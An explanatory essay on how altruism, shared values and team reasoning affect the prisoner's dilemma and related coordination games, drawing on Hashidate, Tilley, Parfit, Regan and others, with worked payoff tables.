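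This also helps describe the sister who would stay silent if the other player did, but not if the other player confessed. No concern weight describes her in Table A, because anyone who passes one threshold passes both. A dislike of inequality does describe her, and so would a habit of returning kindness.

### When players are unsure of each other's concern

If Ruth's better reply depends on what Daniel does, she has to guess his move, and his move may depend on a concern she can't see. Let q be the probability she gives to his staying silent. Her silence then has an expected cost and an expected benefit to him, and Hashidate derives the concern weight at which they balance:

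cutoff = [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)]

| Ruth's belief | Table A | Table A with P = 1 | Table A with R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel will confess (q = 0) | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Either is equally likely (q = 1/2) | 2/3 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| Daniel will stay silent (q = 1) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 |

In Table A, her beliefs about what Daniel will do don't affect her choice. With P = 1, trusting him to stay silent makes her *less* willing to stay silent herself, because her silence does the most good when he confesses. With R = 4, that trust makes her more willing.

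Hashidate's main result concerns tables of the last kind, where fear is larger than temptation. Suppose the players' concern weights are spread evenly between 1/4 and 2/3, and R = 4. If all the players expect silence, the cutoff is 1/4 and they all stay silent. If they all expect confession, the cutoff is 2/3 and they all confess. Each expectation turns out to be correct, even though the people and payoffs are the same in both cases. With P = 1 and the same spread of concern, there is only one equilibrium in which everyone has the same belief, and in it about 54 percent stay silent.

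Hashidate's conclusion that cooperation depends less on how altruistic people are than on what they believe about each other is too strong as a general claim. Beliefs are irrelevant in Table A and, in any table, for players outside the two thresholds. The bad equilibrium in this example is also fragile, as is the one in Hashidate's own numerical example. If players here expected 10 percent to stay silent, about 13 percent would. If they then expected 13 percent, more than 16 percent would, and the share would keep rising.

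The result also depends on leaving out people with very high or very low concern. If we spread the weights evenly from 0 to 1 with R = 4, only one equilibrium remains, in which about 62 percent stay silent. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, reach a similar conclusion with a more general model. Each player has a private tipping point, the chance of the other's cooperation above which she would rather cooperate. Some people always cooperate, some always defect, and the rest have varying tipping points. If the tipping points are spread out enough, there is one equilibrium. But if two conditional cooperators know each other's tipping points, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

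Andreoni and Samuelson tested their model on 110 students, who played 1,100 two-round games. In each round a player could take some points for herself or give three times as many to her partner. The experimenters kept the total stakes fixed and varied the share in the first round. Players earned the most when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. This makes sense if players use the first round to learn about each other, although a player could also cooperate early to exploit her partner later.

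The finding counts against linear concern as a full explanation. Pushing x points takes x from a player and gives her partner 3x whatever the partner does, so both thresholds are 1/3. If players had fixed concern weights, neither information about their partners nor moving the stakes between rounds would affect whether they cooperated. At least some of the students must have had a more conditional motive, or expected others to have one.

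Hashidate adds a further kind of uncertainty, in which a player doubts her own estimate of how altruistic others are and leans toward the worst case. In one example, an estimate that gives the other player a 64 percent chance of being altruistic enough drops to 36 percent under moderate doubt. Hashidate infers that doubt can destroy cooperation. It can when fear is larger than temptation, as with R = 4. But the example uses T = 10, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, where temptation is larger. By Hashidate's own cutoff formula, a player there needs a concern weight of 1 if she expects cooperation and only 1/9 if she expects defection, so pessimism should make her more willing to cooperate. (This part of the paper uses a shortcut that Hashidate describes as an approximation.)

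### Choosing how much to care

If concern can remove a dilemma, two selfish prisoners have a reason to wish they cared about each other. Suppose Ruth could set her own concern weight before the prosecutor's visit, and chose it by how many years of freedom it would bring her. *Angels and devils on our shoulders* (Gouri Suresh and Studtmann, 2025) describes a similar 1994 model by the economist Julio Rotemberg, in which players first pick how altruistic to be, based on their own material gain, and then play the game with those preferences.

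In Table A, choosing how much to care doesn't help the prisoners. A weight above 2/3 makes Ruth stay silent, which adds two years to her sentence whatever Daniel does. A lower weight makes her confess. The prisoners therefore face the same dilemma, with the same four payoffs, when they choose whether to care, and each does better by choosing not to. Letting Daniel see Ruth's choice doesn't help either, because his own weight determines what he does, whatever hers is.

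Visible concern helps when R = 4. The table below shows Ruth's years of freedom if each prisoner picks a weight of 0, 0.5 or 0.8 and can see the other's weight.

| Ruth's weight | Daniel picks 0 | Daniel picks 0.5 | Daniel picks 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 if they trust each other, otherwise 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If Daniel picks 0.5, Ruth gets only 2 by staying selfish, because he sees that she is selfish and confesses. She can get 4 by also picking 0.5. If they can count on trusting each other afterwards, both picking 0.5 is an equilibrium. Both picking 0 is also an equilibrium, so the choice of values now resembles an assurance game, and neither prisoner has to give anything up to reach the better result.

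Natural selection could instead determine how much weight players give to each other's payoffs. Salahshour and Couzin simulated a population of 10,000 initially selfish players. Each player inherits a concern weight, with occasional random mutations, and plays an equilibrium of the game as she values it, but her number of offspring depends only on her material payoff. With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperation evolved only when R was above 4, which is also the threshold above which fear exceeds temptation and conditional cooperators can exist.

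Even then the population kept cycling. Conditional cooperators sometimes fail to trust each other, so unconditional cooperators do slightly better and spread. Defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators. Once defectors are common, conditional cooperators have the advantage again, because they don't let defectors exploit them. Defectors took over whenever R was below 4, so the results fall short of Salahshour and Couzin's claim that evolved concern solves all the known strategic problems of games with two players and two moves. They also assume that every player knows exactly how altruistic the other is, and acknowledge that the results may change without this assumption.

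Evolution might also produce cooperators who have no concern for anyone else. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann describe work by Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull on players who give some weight κ to what they would get if both players made the same choice. In Table A, such a player stays silent when κ is above 2/3, which is also the threshold for a player who has concern for the other. The two behave identically in that game, even though the first considers only her own years in prison.

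Gouri Suresh and Studtmann object to these theories for a different reason. If players care about each other only because it benefits them, or because it benefited their ancestors, then they never decide to be moral. In Gouri Suresh and Studtmann's model, a player chooses a principle and a move at the same time. She chooses either selfishness, and counts only her own material payoff, or empathy, and counts only the other player's. An empathetic player always cooperates and a selfish one always defects, so the four combinations of principle and move reduce to two.

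In Table A, two empathetic players each score 3 and two selfish players each score 2. If Ruth is empathetic and Daniel is selfish, both score 5, because both count Daniel's years of freedom. So one possible result is that one prisoner goes free and the other serves five years, and each is fully satisfied by their own principle. In the other possible result, each player picks empathy with probability (T − P)/[(T − P) + (T − R)], which is 3/5 in Table A.

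Across the four games in the experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, this formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.98 with the actual cooperation rates. But the predicted rates, from 56 to 83 percent, are 20 to 33 percentage points too high. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann warn against a direct comparison because their players know each other, while the subjects in such experiments are usually anonymous.

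A player who compares a score under empathy with a score under selfishness needs an exchange rate between them, which in effect serves as a concern weight like α. The model sets this rate at one to one. If we doubled every empathetic score in Table A, both players would always choose empathy, and if we cut those scores to a third, neither ever would. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann present the model's lack of an adjustable number as an advantage, though they agree that the scale matters and leave it to "higher-order considerations".

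Any choice of values has this problem, because the chooser needs some standard to choose by. If Ruth's standard is her own freedom, she faces the old dilemma one step earlier, in Table A. If she already gives Daniel's freedom enough weight to want to care about him, she had the concern before she chose it. A selfish Ruth might still make herself care about Daniel in Table A, knowing that this will add two years to her sentence whatever he does. By the time the prosecutor arrives, she wants to stay silent, so her silence is not true cooperation. If she truly cooperated at all, she did so when she changed her values.

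## Checking whether people who care about each other still face a dilemma

In a 1994 article, Sheng claimed that altruism solves the prisoner's dilemma, assuming that each player feels sympathy for the other. Tilley replied in 1996, taking him to mean that a lot of mutual sympathy prevents dilemmas and that the lack of it explains why they arise. Tilley thinks counterexamples to this view matter because they stop us from underestimating the problem.

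Table A seems to support Sheng. Two prisoners whose concern weights are above 2/3 both stay silent, however high the weights go. But Sheng's claim is about every game, so one example doesn't prove it.

A prisoner's dilemma arises only if the players rank the outcomes differently, and players who care about each other may still do so. If Ruth most wants Daniel to go free and Daniel most wants Ruth to go free, they are equally unselfish but want different things. They would rank the outcomes alike if both wanted the largest total number of free years and didn't mind who had them.

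### Two people who are too generous

Tilley gives an example with two players, Hester and Lester, who can end up with the following sums of money (Hester's first):

| | Lester plays C | Lester plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Hester plays C** | 20, 20 | 40, 0 |
| **Hester plays D** | 0, 40 | 19, 19 |

Tilley gives only the numbers, but suppose each player starts with 20 dollars and can either keep it (C) or mail it to the other (D). If only one mails the money, the other ends up with 40. If both mail it, each loses a dollar in the exchange. Keeping the money counts as the cooperative move here because both players are better off if both keep it than if both mail it.

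The choice is easy for selfish players. If Lester keeps his money, Hester gets 20 dollars by keeping hers and 0 by mailing it. If he mails his, she gets 40 by keeping hers and 19 by mailing it. So both keep their money and end up with 20 dollars each.

Now suppose that each gives a weight of 0.45 to their own money and 0.55 to the other's. Hester values the outcomes as follows:

| Outcome (her move first) | Her calculation | Utility payoff |
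|---|---|---|
| (D, C) | 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 40 | 22 |
| (C, C) | 0.45 × 20 + 0.55 × 20 | 20 |
| (D, D) | 0.45 × 19 + 0.55 × 19 | 19 |
| (C, D) | 0.45 × 40 + 0.55 × 0 | 18 |

These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, and Lester's are the same with the roles reversed. Each does better by mailing the money whatever the other does, so both mail it and each ends up with 19 dollars, a dollar less than if neither cared about the other. The outcome is also worse by their own generous standards, since each values (C, C) at 20 and (D, D) at 19.

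If each gave both people's money a weight of 0.5 instead, every outcome would have the same value for Hester as for Lester, and they couldn't be in a dilemma. Tilley calls this remedy tenuous because such a small change in the weights undoes it.

The example does depend on the players putting each other first. Weights of 0.45 and 0.55 amount to a concern weight of about 1.22. Suppose that two players have the same material payoffs and the same concern weight, and simply add up the weighted payoffs. A concern weight of 1 or less then never creates a dilemma that selfish players wouldn't already have. (To create one, the players' total payoff when only one defects would have to be higher than when both cooperate and lower than when both defect. That is impossible if both do better when both cooperate.)

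Few people care more about an accomplice than about themselves, but people who care equally about both can make the same mistake if they measure benefits differently. Suppose Hester and Lester each think that a dollar would do the other a fifth more good. Although each gives equal weight to both people's good, each acts like someone with a concern weight of 1.2, so they mail their money as before. Two friends who each insist on paying because the other is harder up may be in this position. Tilley rules it out by stipulating that the players use the same scales, and he notes that using different scales can have the same effect as changing the weights.

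Moderate concern can also do harm without creating a dilemma. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) uses a simple model to show that people who care somewhat about others, but more about themselves, may have less in total than selfish people would. In a small example of how this could happen, Daniel can work or be idle, and if he is idle, Ruth decides whether to support him. If he works, each has 5. If he is idle and she doesn't support him, he has 1 and she has 5. If she does support him, he has 7 and she has 2.

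If Ruth and Daniel are both selfish, she wouldn't support him if he were idle, so he works and they have 10 between them. If both have a concern weight of 0.6, Ruth would support him if he were idle, because she values that outcome at 6.2, compared with 5.6 if she refuses. Daniel knows this and chooses to be idle, which he values at 8.2, compared with 8 for working, so they have only 9 between them. If both weights are 0.8, Daniel works, because he cares enough about how much his idleness would hurt Ruth.

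Tilley argues that dilemmas could still arise if everyone were altruistic, but not if everyone had equal concern for each other, measured on a shared scale. He suspects that people who bring up altruism care only about whether altruism in general would eliminate dilemmas, because they want to show that real people seldom face them. Since real people mostly don't have this exact kind of concern for each other, he expects them to face plenty of dilemmas.

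He is probably right about the actual world, but the exact weights matter less than his example suggests. A guarantee that covers every game requires equal weights, but in a single game a wide range of weights may be enough, as in Table A. Most people are more likely to fall below that range than to care too much.

### Pure altruists

A *pure altruist* gives no weight to her own interests. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes how two pure altruists can both lose. Each can either give herself a larger benefit or give the other a smaller one. If the benefits are worth 3 and 2, each gives the other 2 because she ignores her own gain. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

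A grimmer example comes from Moore, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma*. A grenade lands between two people in a dugout, A and B, while a third person, C, is further away. Each of the first two can get clear of the grenade or fall on it:

| | B gets clear | B falls on it |
|---|---|---|
| **A gets clear** | All three are injured | B dies, A is injured, C is unhurt |
| **A falls on it** | A dies, B is injured, C is unhurt | A and B are seriously injured, C is unhurt |

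A and B are martyrs, and each ignores what happens to himself. If B gets clear, A can fall on the grenade and leave one other person injured, or get clear and leave two others injured. If B falls on it, A can join him, leaving B seriously injured, or get clear and let B die. A therefore prefers to fall on the grenade whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both fall on it and are seriously injured. Each would have preferred that both get clear, because each thinks two injured companions are better than one seriously injured companion.

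Moore uses *minimax*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, to argue for the sacrifice. He doesn't need this rule, since falling on the grenade is better for a martyr whatever the other martyr does. He concludes that the prisoner's dilemma is morally neutral and can arise wherever an outcome depends on several people's actions. He is right that the dilemma is morally neutral, but the second claim is too broad. If A and B also counted their own injuries, and agreed on how bad each outcome was for the group, they would rank the outcomes the same way and couldn't be in a prisoner's dilemma.

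### Parents who put their own children first

Each martyr wants other people to be safe, but A's "other people" are B and C, and B's are A and C. Philosophers call an aim *agent-relative* if it differs from person to person in this way, and *agent-neutral* if it is the same for everyone. For example, wanting my own child to do well is agent-relative, while wanting children in general to do well is agent-neutral. Selfish aims are agent-relative, and so are many unselfish ones.

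Ordinary morality contains many agent-relative aims. Most people think they should put their own children, friends, patients or clients ahead of strangers, at least up to a point. Parfit (1979, *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*) argues that giving them this priority can make people fail by the standards of their own morality, and develops the argument in his later book.

In a case Parfit calls a Parent's Dilemma, two parents, whom we'll call Maria and Tom, can't communicate. Each has a child who faces two harms, one greater than the other. Each parent can save their own child from the lesser harm or the other's child from the greater one.

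| | Tom protects his own child | Tom protects Maria's child |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria protects her own child** | Both children suffer the greater harm | Hers suffers neither harm, his suffers both |
| **Maria protects Tom's child** | Hers suffers both harms, his suffers neither | Both children suffer the lesser harm |

Whatever Tom does, Maria's child is better off if she protects it, and the same goes for Tom and his child. If both do what they think a good parent should, both children suffer the greater harm. Neither parent is selfish, and they agree completely about how parents ought to behave. But this shared belief leads Maria to aim for her child's safety and Tom to aim for his child's.

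Parfit also imagines that the prisoners' lawyers make the choice. In Table A, each lawyer gets a better result for her client by having him confess, whatever the other lawyer does. Both clients therefore confess and serve three years, although neither lawyer has anything to gain for herself.

He calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if it is certain that, when everyone successfully follows it, each person achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. This can happen when the theory gives people different aims, when each person's success depends partly on what others do, and when no one's choice affects anyone else's. It can't happen to a theory that gives everyone the same aim. If people's actions together produce the best outcome by a shared standard, nobody could have improved on it by acting differently, so everyone has successfully followed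 the theory. (Everyone may also follow it successfully without reaching the best outcome, so a shared aim doesn't guarantee success.)

### Whether self-defeat counts against a morality

A defender of ordinary morality could say that self-defeat is unfortunate but doesn't prove the morality wrong. Selfishness also defeats itself in a prisoner's dilemma, yet Parfit doesn't think this makes the theory that each person should do what is best for himself fail in its own terms. The theory is about what is rational for each individual. Each prisoner who follows it does better for himself than he otherwise would, and the theory doesn't imply that the prisoners will do well together.

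Parfit holds moral theories to a higher standard. He argues that, at the very least, a morality shouldn't defeat itself when everybody follows it successfully. Maria might answer that she did her duty and that morality requires nothing more. Parfit replies that the aims behind the duty also matter, because telling parents to protect their children would be a pointless test of obedience if it made no difference whether the children were safe.

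Another possible objection is that Parfit assumes *consequentialism*, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters. But his argument relies only on Maria and Tom each having a child who is worse off, which matters by that parent's own standard. He doesn't need to add up the harms to the two children. This is a good reply, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a parent's duty is to stand by her child whatever the result. That person and Parfit disagree about whether a morality has to work as a code for a group or only has to tell each person what to do.

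Parfit would keep ordinary morality and revise it where it is self-defeating. In those cases everyone should ideally act in the way that better achieves each person's own moral aims, so Maria and Tom should protect each other's children. If some people won't do this, the others still should if enough of them will.

Suppose ten families live by fishing. Each can limit its catch, which takes 4 units from its own children but adds 1 unit to the future catch of every family, including its own. If n families limit their catch, the children in each of those families gain n − 4 units, so they are better off than if no family had done so when n is at least 5. On Parfit's view, a parent who expects at least five families to take part ought to join them. But whatever the others do, limiting her catch leaves her own children 3 units worse off than if she didn't, so love for them won't be enough to make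 her join, and she needs the revised morality as a reason to do it.

Parfit thinks it is better on the whole if parents go on loving their children as they do, even though loving them less would let them follow the revised rule more often. In his most extreme case, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children survive, but if both save the other's, six do. Parfit accepts that loving parents may find it impossible to let their own child die. He expects fewer exceptions to the rule for governments, which should be able to stop putting their own citizens first when all their citizens would gain.

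Parfit's solution is still in use. Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau object to agent-relative consequentialism, which tells each person to bring about the best outcome by a standard that differs from person to person. They point out that the theory sometimes forbids an act even though the outcome would be preferable if everyone did it. Hammerton (2020) argues in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* that this problem is closely related to Parfit's and that a version of Parfit's revision solves it.

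### Motives that would lead people to cooperate

Parfit lists five ways in which people might come to make the more altruistic choice in a dilemma. Applied to Ruth's choice in Table A, they are:

1. Confessing becomes impossible, for example because the prosecutor withdraws her offer.
2. Ruth's situation changes so that silence is better for her, for example because a gang has started to punish informers.
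3. Ruth changes so that silence is better for her, and she stays silent for that reason. She might now find it unbearable to be an informer.
4. Ruth becomes disposed to stay silent whether or not this is better for her, and because of the change in her, silence happens to be no worse for her.
5. Ruth becomes disposed to stay silent, and silence is still worse for her.

Parfit says that the first four changes remove the dilemma, while the fifth solves the practical problem but leaves the dilemma in place. He judges outcomes by what is better for Ruth, so his payoffs measure welfare. If they measured her all-things-considered preferences, the fifth change might remove the dilemma too, because she might now prefer (C, C) to (D, C).

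He then describes four moral motives that could produce such changes. We can sort them by whether they give Ruth a new goal or limit how she pursues her old one.

| Motive | When Ruth stays silent | Effect on her goal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | When she and Daniel have promised each other to | She still wants her freedom but won't break her word to get it |
| Reluctance to free-ride | When she expects Daniel to stay silent | Unclear: she may want to do her share, or merely refuse to profit from his |
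| Kantian universalizing, or doing only what one could rationally want everyone to do | Always, since she couldn't rationally want both of them to confess | She can keep her goal but won't pursue it in ways that fail this test |
| Sufficient altruism | When her concern for Daniel is strong enough | Daniel's freedom becomes part of her goal |

Of these motives, only altruism clearly changes the players' goals. Two prisoners can be trustworthy and still each most want to go free while the other stays in prison.

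Each motive also has practical limits. Trustworthiness helps only if people can first make promises, which is hard to arrange in large groups. Parfit imagines a community of 1,000 people in which each promises to cooperate provided that at least 900 others make the same promise. If fewer than 900 others join, a person's promise doesn't bind her. If more than 900 do, the scheme would have gone ahead without her, so she gains nothing by binding herself to contribute. Promising benefits her only if exactly 900 others join, which is very unlikely. A reluctance to free-ride would overcome this problem, because she wouldn't want to stay outside the scheme. But people with this motive first need some assurance that others will cooperate, which the motive itself doesn't provide.

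Parfit defines sufficient altruism as enough concern for others, up to an equal concern for everyone including oneself. He excludes pure altruists, who ignore their own interests. Many people think that even sufficient altruism fails to produce cooperation in large groups, because one person's contribution makes no difference and an altruist has no reason to make a sacrifice that helps nobody.

Parfit rejects this reasoning using an example by the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A hundred armed bandits arrive at a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but by the end nobody has any lunch. If none of the bandits had done any harm, the villagers would still have their beans.

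Once we count small effects, people in a larger group can need less concern for others to cooperate. In the village with ten families, a family that holds back loses 3 units overall and gives the others 9 in total, so a parent will hold back if she gives other children more than a third of the weight she gives her own. If there were a hundred families and each still gained 1 unit, the others would gain 99, and a weight just above 1/33 would be enough.

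### Equal concern among people who don't share it

Even if two people care equally about each other, they may have to deal with someone who doesn't. Almeida (1999), in *Too Much (And Not Enough) of a Good Thing*, describes a prisoner's dilemma for three players, whom he calls Row, Column and Side. Each gets 5 if all three cooperate and 4 if all three defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the others do. Side is selfish and defects. Row and Column are then left with these payoffs:

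| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 0 | 4, 4 |

If Row and Column are also selfish, both defect and get 4 each. If they give equal weight to each other's payoffs, each values an outcome at the average of their two payoffs, which is 3 if both cooperate, 4 if both defect, and 2.5 if they make different moves. Each then wants to do whatever the other does. They may both defect and get 4, but they may also both cooperate and get 3, or make different moves. Almeida uses this to attack the common assumption that when some people defect, the rest are still better off cooperating among themselves.

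The selfish pair's advantage is smaller than it looks. They are certain of getting 4, but the other pair can get 4 too. If Row and Column were fully agent-neutral, they would also count Side's payoff. The three players get 12 in total whether Row and Column both cooperate or both defect, so Row and Column would consider these outcomes equally good. But the total falls to 10 if they make different moves, so they would still need to make the same one. Almeida concludes that people who want to do well as individuals in such games don't need anything as demanding as agent-neutral morality, but he doesn't conclude that this morality is collectively irrational.

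He makes a similar point about two-player games. The table below uses the payoffs from three of his games and shows what players do if they are selfish, weigh both players equally, or give 0.8 of their concern to the other player.

| T, R, P, S in material payoffs | Selfish players | Equal concern | Mostly concerned for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
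| 5, 4, 3, 0 | Both defect | Both cooperate if they trust each other | Both cooperate |
| 0, 3.5, 3, 5 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate if they trust each other | Both defect |

In the second game only the very altruistic players are sure to cooperate, and in the third only the selfish ones are. Almeida concludes that how well people do depends on the games they face. This is true of whether they are sure to cooperate, but players with equal concern still have an advantage because they face no prisoner's dilemma in these games, while each of the other two kinds of player faces at least one. Their remaining problem is trusting each other to cooperate, as in an assurance game.

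### Which kinds of shared concern remove a dilemma

People can share values in several ways, and only one of them rules out every prisoner's dilemma.

| What the players share | Effect on prisoner's dilemmas |
|---|---|
| A single ranking of the outcomes, as with equal concern on a shared scale | Rules them all out |
| Some concern for each other, but less than for themselves | Removes those in which the concern is strong enough and leaves the rest |
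| More concern for each other than for themselves | Removes many selfish dilemmas and creates new ones |
| A belief that people should put their own children or clients first | Can create dilemmas between people who are not selfish |
| A limit on how they pursue their aims, such as keeping promises | Can lead them to cooperate without giving them the same aims |

We can check whether players share a single ranking of outcomes or only care about each other by asking each to list the outcomes from best to worst, using names instead of words like "my" or "the other". Hester and Lester might each say they most want the other to be rich. But their lists differ when they use names. Hers begins with "Lester has 40 dollars and Hester has nothing", and his begins with "Hester has 40 dollars and Lester has nothing".

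## Checking whether people with identical values still need to cooperate

Tilley points out that two people who rank every outcome alike can't be in a prisoner's dilemma. In Table A, equal concern is enough to keep both prisoners silent. But with other prison terms, two people who agree about which outcome is best may still fail to reach it.

### Equal concern without assurance

Suppose the prosecutor changes her offer, so that two silent prisoners serve one year each and two who confess serve two years each. T is still 5 and S is still 0, but R is now 4 and P is 3, as in one of Almeida's games. Selfish prisoners would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Ruth and Daniel, who count each other's years equally, both value the outcomes like this:

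| | Daniel stays silent | Daniel confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth stays silent** | 8 | 5 |
| **Ruth confesses** | 5 | 6 |

Mutual silence is an equilibrium, because a prisoner who switches alone lowers the total from 8 to 5. Mutual confession is also an equilibrium, because switching alone lowers the total from 6 to 5. If Daniel confesses, Ruth loses three years by staying silent and he gains only two, so she won't stay silent if she counts their years equally. By the threshold formula, she would need a concern weight above 1.5 to do so.

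Let q be the probability that Daniel stays silent. Silence is worth 8q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 3q to Ruth, and confessing is worth 5q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − q, so silence is better when q is above 1/4. This threshold is low, but Ruth can't work out q from her values alone. Daniel has the same values and will stay silent if he thinks she is likely enough to. To predict his move, she has to know what he predicts about hers, which depends on what he thinks she predicts about his.

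Tilley has a game in which equal concern creates a problem that selfish players don't have. Hester and Lester can win these sums of money (Hester's first):

| | Lester plays C | Lester plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Hester plays C** | 9, 9 | 10, 0 |
| **Hester plays D** | 0, 10 | 9, 9 |

If Hester is selfish, C gets her 9 dollars instead of 0 when Lester plays C, and 10 instead of 9 when he plays D. The same is true for him, so two selfish players both choose C and get 9 each. If they instead weigh both people's money equally, each values an outcome at the average of the two sums, which is 9 if their moves match and 5 if they don't. C is then no longer always the better move, because each does best by matching the other. Matching on C is worth the same as matching on D, so they can't use the averages to decide which to play. If both toss a coin, their moves will differ half the time and they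 will average 7.

Tilley thinks such a game arguably has no solution for rational players, because each would first need a definite expectation about what the other will do, and nothing in the payoffs supports one. They could copy selfish players, who would both choose C, but this works only if each expects the other to have the same idea.

### Regan's two people with buttons

In Ruth and Daniel's new game, one matching pair is clearly better than the other, so we might expect two sensible people to choose it. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) examined whether morality requires them to. He started from *act-utilitarianism*, the view that an act is right if no other act available to the person would have better consequences.

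His two characters, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence the other. The outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither pushes, and 0 if only one pushes. If both push, each has acted rightly, since holding back would have reduced the value from 10 to 0. The same is true if neither pushes, since pushing alone would have reduced it from 6 to 0. Both can therefore do everything act-utilitarianism requires and still produce an outcome worth 4 less than the best one available.

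Regan thinks utilitarians have tried to satisfy two intuitions that are easy to confuse. The first is that a moral theory should be a good one for each person to follow, given what everyone else is doing. The second is that it should produce the best results when everyone follows it. Act-utilitarianism satisfies only the first intuition.

However, it never forbids the best result. If a group is producing its best possible results, no member could improve them by acting differently, so every member acts rightly, as in Parfit's argument about shared aims. But every member can also act rightly when the group falls short of its best results, as when neither Whiff nor Poof pushes.

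The simplest reply from defenders of act-utilitarianism is that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that two rational, well-meaning people who understand the situation will choose the moves that lead to the highest total. Regan agrees that pushing is sensible but observes that Mackie never mentions the act-utilitarian principle in his argument. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, the principle requires Whiff not to push either.

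A more careful reply is that Whiff, who knows nothing about Poof's intentions, should treat Poof's two moves as equally likely. Pushing is then worth 5 on average and holding back is worth 3, so both push. (The same method would keep Ruth and Daniel silent, because silence has the higher average, 6.5 to 5.5.) Regan shows that the method works here by luck. Suppose we change only one outcome, so that Whiff pushing alone is worth 5 instead of 0. Whiff's averages are now 7.5 for pushing and 3 for holding back, so he pushes. Poof's are 5 for pushing and 5.5 for holding back, so he doesn't. They get 5, which is worse than if both had pushed or neither had.

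They could also agree beforehand to push. But if Poof breaks the agreement, Whiff should break it too, so they satisfy act-utilitarianism whether both keep their word or both break it. Most people would say that the agreement makes each of them expect the other to push. Regan asks why it should, when each will keep his word only if doing so has the best results. Mackie and Peter Singer argued that even a slight effect on expectations would be enough, because each person's confidence would increase the other's, but Regan sees no reason to assume any effect at all.

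This seems too strict for real people. Whiff only has to assign a probability above 3/8 to Poof pushing, and most of us have learned from experience that people usually keep their promises. But two people could have identical values without that experience.

### Regan's remedy

Regan also proves that no theory can meet his standard if it only specifies which act each person should do. In the button case, if Poof ignores the theory and doesn't push, the theory must require Whiff not to push, because pushing would bring about 0 instead of 6. Likewise, it must require Poof not to push if Whiff doesn't. So if neither pushes, both have done what the theory requires, but they have 6 when they could have had 10.

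His own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, therefore also specifies how a person should reach her decision:

1. She holds herself ready to do her part in the best plan for everyone who is willing to cooperate.
2. She works out which other people are willing and understand the situation.
3. She finds out what the remaining people are doing, or how they would respond.
4. She identifies the best plan for the cooperators, given the behaviour of everyone else.
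5. She does her part in it.

If Whiff and Poof both go through the theory's steps correctly, each counts the other as a cooperator, and their best joint plan is to push. If neither pushes, at least one of them hasn't followed the theory. Someone who finds nobody to cooperate with does what act-utilitarianism requires. So if Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff doesn't push either, and they get 6.

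The second step is the hard one because whether Poof is available as a partner depends partly on whether he has recognised Whiff as available, which depends on whether Whiff has recognised him. The economist Roy Harrod had suggested a similar idea, and the philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed it as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan argues that it is neither. Even if he is right, the remedy works only as well as people can recognise each other.

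This can matter outside examples with buttons. *Doing Our Best* (Hayward, 2023) discusses effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They have argued that a rational altruist should give to charity instead of risking her efforts on political reform, because reform depends on the cooperation of many others. Suppose a hundred altruists can each do 1 unit of good by donating, or can join a campaign for a reform worth 300 units that will fail unless all of them join. If the others donate, anyone who campaigns achieves nothing. All hundred may therefore donate and do 100 units of good instead of 300, although they have the same goal and each has made the best choice given what the others did.

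### Asking what we should do

Game theorists study this problem in a game even simpler than Regan's. Two players each choose High or Low. Both get 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Almost all experimental subjects choose High, according to *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation* (Colman, 2024). But *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) says that standard game theory can't explain why. The theory assumes that each player chooses the best reply to what they expect the other to do. High is the best reply if the other player will choose it with a probability above 1/3, but neither player can find a reason to expect this without assuming that the other already has a reason to choose High.

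Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed that people sometimes reason in another way, which they called *team reasoning*. *Theories of Team Agency* (2007) sets it out as rules for getting from premises to a conclusion about what to do, and compares it with ordinary individual reasoning. In simplified form, the two arguments for High are:

- *Individual reasoning*: I expect the other player to choose High. If she does, High gets me the most. So I should choose High.
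- *Team reasoning*: We can choose any pair of moves. High and High gets us the most. So we should choose that pair, and I should do my part by choosing High.

The second argument assumes that the other player is reasoning as a member of the same team, but it doesn't begin with a prediction of her move. *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* (Petersson 2016) counts Regan, Bacharach and Sugden among those who trace the standard puzzles of game theory to the assumption that only individuals are agents. Regan's cooperator closely resembles a team reasoner, since she also looks for the best joint plan and does her part in it.

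Bacharach allowed for players who don't reason as a team. According to *Universalizing and The We*, he held that a person reasons as a team when she sees the situation through a frame that includes the concept of "we", and he assigned a probability to her seeing it that way. If Ruth thinks there is more than one chance in four that Daniel sees their situation this way, she does better to stay silent, even if he would otherwise certainly confess. Bacharach took the probability as given, but was dissatisfied with this because it doesn't explain the decision to join a team.

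### Changing the payoffs or changing who is asking

Concern for the other player changes the payoffs. Ruth adds Daniel's years to her own, then asks what she should do given what he will do. With team reasoning, the payoffs stay the same, but she asks what the two of them should do.

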